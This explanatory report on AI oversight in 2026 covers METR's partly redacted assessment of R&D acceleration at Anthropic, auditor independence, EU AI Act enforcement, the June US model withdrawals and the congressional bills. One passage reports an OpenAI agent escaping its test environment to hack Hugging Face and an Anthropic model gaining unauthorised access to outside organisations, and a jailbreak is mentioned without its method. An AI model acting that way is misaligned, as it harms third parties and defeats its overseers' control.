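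Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times the old rate. Part of the evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, this score had risen at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

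METR thought AI was responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, but was substantially uncertain. Anthropic's staff disagreed about the share. In informal polls, they estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. It does not contradict the main estimate, because researchers who work faster still have to wait for experiments and training runs to finish.

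Readers cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative for its conclusions about risk. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) points out that the redactions covered METR's reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), they also covered METR's analysis of what might slow progress down.

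Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, said many of METR's conclusions matched his own. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), he accepted that the redactions made the work harder for outsiders to verify, but defended them because the missing details had commercial value and might help rivals speed up. This is a fair argument, since publishing how to speed up AI development could itself be dangerous. It is also a reason to show the evidence to a second evaluator or a government body, and Mowshowitz wants Congress to see the full report.

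The public and private versions of Anthropic's August Risk Report gave different impressions of how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The public version described the speedup as significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version put the central estimate just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR used figures in the private report to calculate that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

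METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR was able to discover how close Anthropic's own estimate was to that threshold, which readers of the public report could not have done. It published this on 5 November, almost four months after 15 July.

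### The threshold declaration

The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters because Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated progress is a doubling, meaning two years' progress in one. If models normally gained the equivalent of a ninefold increase in computing power each year, the doubled rate would be 81-fold. The threshold is met only if the company observes or expects progress at twice both the rate it would otherwise expect and the fastest sustained rate it achieved without much help from AI, and if automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the increase.

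In early November, Anthropic wrote in its share filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 6 November, Ajeya Cotra wrote that Anthropic seemed to have crossed it already. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and had not seen the unredacted report. Anthropic made its declaration on 10 November, and METR's report may have hastened it.

It is somewhat unclear when the compulsory review begins, because Anthropic based the declaration partly on models it had not yet built. The rule applies to a Risk Report covering a model that crosses the threshold, and Anthropic could argue that none of its current models does. The better reading is that the rule already applies, because according to the policy, the threshold is meant to match the policy's definition of a highly capable model. But the RSO interprets the policy when its meaning is unclear.

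METR's two November publications both came before the declaration, so they do not settle the matter. One reviewed a section of the August Risk Report, and the other assessed the pace of research at Anthropic rather than a Risk Report. Anthropic can take up to six months between Risk Reports, so the next may not arrive until February 2027. The reviewer then has 30 days to comment, so the first compulsory review might not appear until March, unless the Trust requests one sooner.

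### Who pays and who grants access

SE Gyges examined METR's independence in a September 2026 essay, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* METR's own disclosures provide part of the answer. METR is funded by donations, and its policy is to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and disclose the rest. In August 2026, it reported raising about $71 million in commitments in six months. METR took no payment for the Anthropic assessment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing data.

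METR also insists on the right to disclose that a company has redacted material and to say whether METR's own findings depended on it. Without that right, readers of the November assessment would not have known how much they had to take on trust.

Evaluators depend more heavily on companies for access. Anthropic could refuse individual requests during the assessment, and an evaluator that a company stops inviting has much less to report. Working with several companies helps. Each developer that participated in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* gave METR access to its most capable internal model, but METR needed the developers' approval to disclose non-public information.

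METR has criticised Anthropic in public, which is good evidence of candour. But in both reviews of Anthropic's Risk Reports, it faulted the argument while accepting that the risk was low. Nobody yet knows what would happen to the relationship if METR concluded that a valuable model was too dangerous to use.

A field experiment in Gujarat, India, shows how badly audits can go when the audited firm has more control over the audit. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Researchers randomly divided 473 plants into two groups (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013, *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*). Plants in one group kept choosing and paying their own auditors. For the other group, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other technicians repeat some of the measurements.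 In the second year, they also paid these auditors more for accuracy.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, but 59% actually did. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied. The plants then cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations.

The comparison with AI is imperfect. METR and Transluce do not take fees from the companies they assess, so they lack the Gujarat auditors' most obvious motive to lie. The experiment also changed several things at once, so it is hard to know how much random assignment would achieve alone. And a technician can check an auditor's reading by measuring the chimney again, but nobody has an equally reliable way to check whether a model is safe.

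Still, two of the reforms could carry over. Someone other than the developer could assign the evaluator, and a second team could repeat part of the first team's work using the same confidential evidence. The second reform would have been particularly useful for METR's assessment, because the analysts disagreed and outsiders could not see why.

### Designs for a permanent system

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., January 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels that describe how much confidence an audit deserves. The lowest involves an audit of limited duration, and the highest requires continuous checks that would work even if the company tried to deceive the auditor. The 2026 pilots are nearer the lowest level. The labels would stop a company from presenting six weeks of restricted access as equivalent to permanent oversight.

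A high level would not by itself stop a developer from hiring a friendly auditor, though. If the developer both chooses and pays the auditor, an auditor that misses a serious problem mainly risks its reputation, and it may lose more business by finding the problem than by missing it.

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, developed a proposal for "regulatory markets", in which a government sets the safety outcomes it wants and licenses private regulators to achieve them. Each developer must choose and pay one of these regulators. The government supervises the regulators and can withdraw the licence of any that fails.

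This could draw in technical experts a government would struggle to hire, and competition might produce better ways of checking models. But developers would have a reason to choose the most lenient regulator, much as the Gujarat plants did. A licence is a strong deterrent only if the government can detect bad work before an accident, and it would need considerable expertise of its own to do that.

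The Institute for Law and AI's alternative is compulsory liability insurance. A developer would have to find an insurer willing to cover the harm its models might cause. The insurer could demand an audit, charge more for a risky model or refuse to cover it. Unlike an ordinary auditor, it would lose its own money if it underestimated the danger, so it would have good reason to hire sceptical experts.

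Insurance works best for accidents that are costly but survivable. Insurers have little past experience to use in pricing an AI catastrophe, and none can lose more than it owns. Losses beyond that amount don't affect the insurer, so its premiums would understate the risks that safety cases for the most powerful models are supposed to address.

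## Governments: safety institutes, the EU AI Act and United States powers

Only a government can force a developer to keep a model off the market, but the public bodies that test AI models in Britain and the United States lack this power. The US government used it in June 2026, acting on a tip to officials who had taken no part in testing the model.

### The safety institutes

Britain and the United States announced AI safety institutes in November 2023. Britain's is now called the AI Security Institute, and the American one is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce. The British institute tests whether a model could help someone make biological or chemical weapons or carry out cyberattacks, whether it could escape human control, and how easily users can get around its safeguards. CAISI does similar work but concentrates on threats to national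 security.

Both institutes depend on companies for access to models. Since 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI have let CAISI test their models before release, and many other leading developers have agreed to do the same, according to the James Madison Institute, a think tank in Florida. The developer decides what to do about the results. Neither institute can block a release, and a developer can leave a voluntary system at any time, as Sexton (2026) points out in *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way.

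Governments' main advantage over private evaluators is access to classified information. To judge whether a model makes a biological weapon easier to build, a tester has to know which steps are hard, and governments classify much of that knowledge.

Sexton puts CAISI's budget at $15 million. He considers this too little to assess models systematically and wants Congress to provide at least $100 million a year. Britain gave the taskforce that became its institute an initial £100 million, which was not an annual budget. The European Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff just before it gained its enforcement powers (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

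### What a public judge needs

Other industries give some idea of how large such a body should be. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares nine auditing regimes, including those for aircraft, medical software, radio devices, company accounts and the cybersecurity of nuclear plants. It divides an audit into three jobs: designing the method, collecting the evidence and judging it.

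Public bodies did more of the auditing where the risks were severe and uncertain, the safety claims were expensive to check, the information was sensitive and a few firms dominated the market. In nuclear cybersecurity, the operator helps collect the evidence but a public body judges it. Private parties do most of the auditing of radio devices, because there are too many devices for an agency to examine and a bad one does little harm.

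Advanced AI looks more like nuclear power on most of these measures. Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies take part directly in the most sensitive model tests, especially those that require access to a model's internal workings. Private auditors, under public supervision, would handle reviews of company governance, most security audits and simpler tests.

This would take hundreds of staff in a jurisdiction the size of the US or EU. Many would have to be technical specialists, who make up more than 70% of audit teams at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Investigating one threat could take up to a dozen people, so the Commission's 36 evaluators could handle about three at once. Stein and colleagues give $122,000 as the salary of a nuclear cybersecurity analyst. At that salary, CAISI's whole budget would pay for about 120 people, with nothing left for computing power. AI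 specialists are usually paid much more.

These figures are rough. The study scales its staffing estimates to a US industry worth $25 billion in 2024, and AI has grown quickly since then, so the estimates are probably too low. The study also describes how countries arrange their audits without measuring which arrangements work best.

Staff also need access that doesn't depend on the company's goodwill. In several of the nine industries, public bodies saw firms' information over many years and turned what they learned into standards. Private auditors could then take over more of the work. This is a good reason for governments to start with more direct involvement in AI than they may eventually need.

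### The EU AI Act

The European Union has the most detailed written rules on who may do what. Its AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes a model is in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

The developer makes the first decision. Article 55 requires it to test the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. Most leading developers have signed the Code of Practice, a voluntary document that explains how to meet these duties. A signatory sets its own criteria for acceptable risk and applies them to the model, usually with some outside evaluation. It then normally sends a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, by the time the model goes on the market.

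The developer doesn't need the AI Office's approval and doesn't have to wait for a reply. The report is close to a safety case, but its author is also its first judge. The Commission can step in afterwards, using powers set out in five articles:

- **Article 90:** A panel of independent scientists can alert the AI Office to a model that may pose a systemic risk.
- **Article 91:** The Commission can demand documents and information.
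- **Article 92:** If these are insufficient, or if it suspects a systemic risk, the Commission can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can ask for access to the source code.
- **Article 93:** The Commission can require the developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
- **Article 101:** The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel or change the fine.

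These enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the Commission can also evaluate models before release but is not required to.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (TIC's en la Web, 2026) reports that the requests went to more than 30 providers. Some concerned the safety of the most advanced models, and others concerned copyright and transparency.

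Two incidents that summer made the safety requests more urgent. An OpenAI agent had escaped from its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. According to a Euronews report relayed in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the AI Office had found that the documents the two companies volunteered were insufficient. On 11 September, a Commission spokesman said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026), but the enforcement known so far has not gone beyond questions.

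Legal experts dispute whether the Act applies to the incidents. It mainly covers models that companies put on the European market, and it exempts research and testing before that point. An agent that breaks out during a test could therefore harm a European company without the Act covering the model behind it. The Commission might answer that a developer's duties cover a model's whole life, but that argument would apply only to models the developer eventually sells in Europe.

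California's SB 53, a 2025 law, is weaker: large developers must publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state, but they do not need anyone's approval. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) predicts that how California implements the law will affect AI governance well beyond the state.

### The United States in June 2026

The US had no law requiring anyone to approve an AI model, but in June 2026 its government removed two models from public use and delayed the full release of a third.

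On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order calling for a "voluntary framework" under which the government could examine the most capable models before release. According to *Trump signs executive order for AI testing*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the review would last up to 30 days, down from 90 in an earlier draft, and the administration classified the details. Section 3(c) stated that nothing in it authorised compulsory licensing, but NYU Stern's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* noted that the same section provided for a government benchmark of dangerous capabilities, which a compulsory system would need.

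On 12 June, the Department of Commerce applied export controls to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The Brennan Center (2026) described the order as a ban on foreigners using Fable 5, but Anthropic had to withdraw both models from everyone, including Americans.

The evidence was a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards, that another company had found and reported to the administration. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* says this company was apparently Amazon. It calls the decision "entirely arbitrary" because it was not based on formal tests or agreed thresholds. Sexton adds that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had similar capabilities and faced no such order.

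Anthropic had no published standard to meet and no clear route of appeal. US law exempts most export-control decisions from the usual judicial review of government agencies. The legal basis also looked weak. Export rules can treat releasing technology to a foreigner inside the US as an export. But according to a Harvard Law Review essay, the commerce department had said that potential access to outputs that do not yet exist is not a "release". The government could have tried to put the models themselves on its control list, but it had rescinded the relevant rule in May 2025.

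The models returned on 1 July, after 19 days. Sexton writes that the administration neither explained its decision nor said what had changed to make the models safe.

On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. The government had vetted these partners, according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), and OpenAI objected to such a process becoming the long-term default. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

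The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued that the supposedly voluntary programme was really a system of compulsory approval. The more left-wing Center for American Progress, which takes a different view of AI regulation, agreed. Just Security had predicted that the courts would quickly stop any permit system without a basis in statute, but a company that expects retaliation may comply instead of suing, and then no court can rule.

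The decision to restrict Fable and Mythos might have been right. The Center for American Progress accepts that another administration might have done the same. But the government had tried to designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and was fighting the company in court over it, so it had a possible motive besides safety. Without published criteria, nobody outside the government can tell a sound safety decision from a punishment. Even a correct decision made this way does little for public trust, and other developers can't learn from it which safeguards are good enough.

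The administration reportedly completed the voluntary framework in August but did not publish it. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, is suing for information about it (Allen 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). *The Many Open Questions* (Conner 2026) lists basic facts that remain unknown, including which models the framework covers and whether it stops developers from sharing them with foreign governments. If it does, the British institute could lose access to American models even if the companies were willing to share them.

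The White House Accord gives six companies until the end of December to hire external safety auditors. Deadlines for control standards and board reviews follow in January, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The deadlines are public, but the accord is nonbinding (Political Wire, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026).

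### Proposals for a legal decision-maker

Sexton wants Congress to replace these improvised decisions with compulsory vetting. Each new frontier model would need an independent evaluation of whether it is safe to release before it launched. A model that failed could not go on sale. Decisions to block a model would expire after a set time and be reversible where possible, and the evaluations would be as open as practical. Trusted defenders of critical infrastructure would get each model first.

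Sexton thinks CAISI could be the judge, with easy access to classified information, or the government could license private verifiers, much as Hadfield and Clark proposed. He finds that the second approach, as Congress first drafted it in the FRONTIER Act introduced in July, does not solve the problem. Under the Act, a verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce, who could then suspend the model, but nobody would have to decide before launch whether the public should get it.

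By early December, Congress had three serious bills on frontier AI, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare in *The strongest AI bills yet*. All three would create a regulator in the Department of Commerce and let the government block dangerous models.

| Bill | Who tests | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Meet federal safety standards, with tests before internal or public deployment |
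| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Get approval before releasing a model |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verification organisations | Undergo evaluation, but with no binding federal safety standards |

MONITOR addresses Sexton's complaint most directly, because each release would need approval first. SAFE also covers internal deployment, including models the public never sees. It would let CAISI limit how fast a company's models improve and require human oversight of AI research. Hashim and colleagues consider SAFE the strongest of the three but criticise its timetable. The Secretary of Commerce could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to come into force.

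Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed his own outline on 30 November. He wants companies to assess the risks whenever they start training a frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would then test the models, and the government could block training, internal deployment or release if the risk to the public was unacceptable. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, quotes Amodei's condition that decisions follow a "well-defined administrative process" to prevent "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". The second phrase fairly describes what had happened to Anthropic in June.

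Amodei would have a qualified agency block models that pass certain capability thresholds without adequate safeguards. The agency's power would extend to training, whereas Sexton's plan would stop a model only at release. In *AI*, technology commentator Parekh (2026) calls the result "something close to a license to train". He contrasts it with a proposal OpenAI's leaders published the same day, which also called for limits on how capable AI becomes but gave the government no role in enforcing them.

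In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei writes that the risks depend heavily on the choices of developers and the societies that govern them. He also argues that voluntary rules are not enough, because one company's defection could endanger the public. This is similar to Bowman's LeCun Test, which holds that rules should work even on a developer whose leaders don't believe in the danger. A law can pass that test more easily than a company policy if the government enforcing it takes the danger seriously.

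### Objections to government approval

Amodei's plan had a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic, according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026). One obvious objection is regulatory capture, in which an agency ends up serving the companies it regulates. A large company can afford lawyers, tests and long reviews more easily than a new competitor can, so strict rules may protect the companies that asked for them. The agency would probably also hire many of its experts from those companies.

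Sexton proposes applying the rules only to frontier models and keeping the burden low enough for competitors to bear. This protects small firms far behind the frontier, but it does much less for a newcomer about to reach it. Publishing the reasons for each decision would help more, since rivals could then see whether the agency had treated everyone alike.

Political misuse is a more serious worry since June. The James Madison Institute argues that even a well-meant power to hold back models will eventually become a political tool. The Center for American Progress describes two hypothetical cases: a president gives one party early access to a new model before an election, or holds back a model to help a rival company in which he has invested. Secret rules would make such misuse hard to detect.

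The events of June also weaken this objection, because they showed that a president can already hold back a model without a licensing law. Congress therefore has to decide whether to limit that power. The Center for American Progress wants any restriction to be temporary, public and open to challenge in court, perhaps with a congressional override. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system, even though it is unclear whether a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) count as speech. US courts have traditionally expected speech-licensing systems to use clear standards, decide quickly and allow prompt judicial review. Those would be good rules for licensing AI models even if the Constitution doesn't require them.

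Moving the decision to private verifiers would reduce the president's influence only if their decisions were final. In the version of FRONTIER that Sexton examined, the Secretary of Commerce, whom the president appoints, would still make the final decision.

Governments are also slow. Developers release new models every few months, but Sexton notes that agencies like the FDA can take years to act. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, Tolkien's talking tree, who needs a day to greet another tree.

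A legal deadline would help, and the GPT-5.6 case suggests that officials can meet one. The government approved the model's broad launch 12 days after its limited release. Nobody outside knows what the government checked in that time, so the case shows only that it can decide quickly. The law would also need to specify what happens when the agency misses the deadline. If the model goes on sale automatically, an understaffed agency will approve models it has not examined. If the model stays off the market, the agency can block it by doing nothing.

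Lack of expertise may be the hardest problem. More money would let CAISI hire more people, but it could not buy the reliable assurance methods that Buhl and colleagues found missing. Because a safety case puts the burden of proof on the developer, an agency can at least refuse a weak one. But if no developer can make a strong argument, the agency would have to block every model above a certain level or decide how much unproven risk to accept, and the second choice is as much political as technical.
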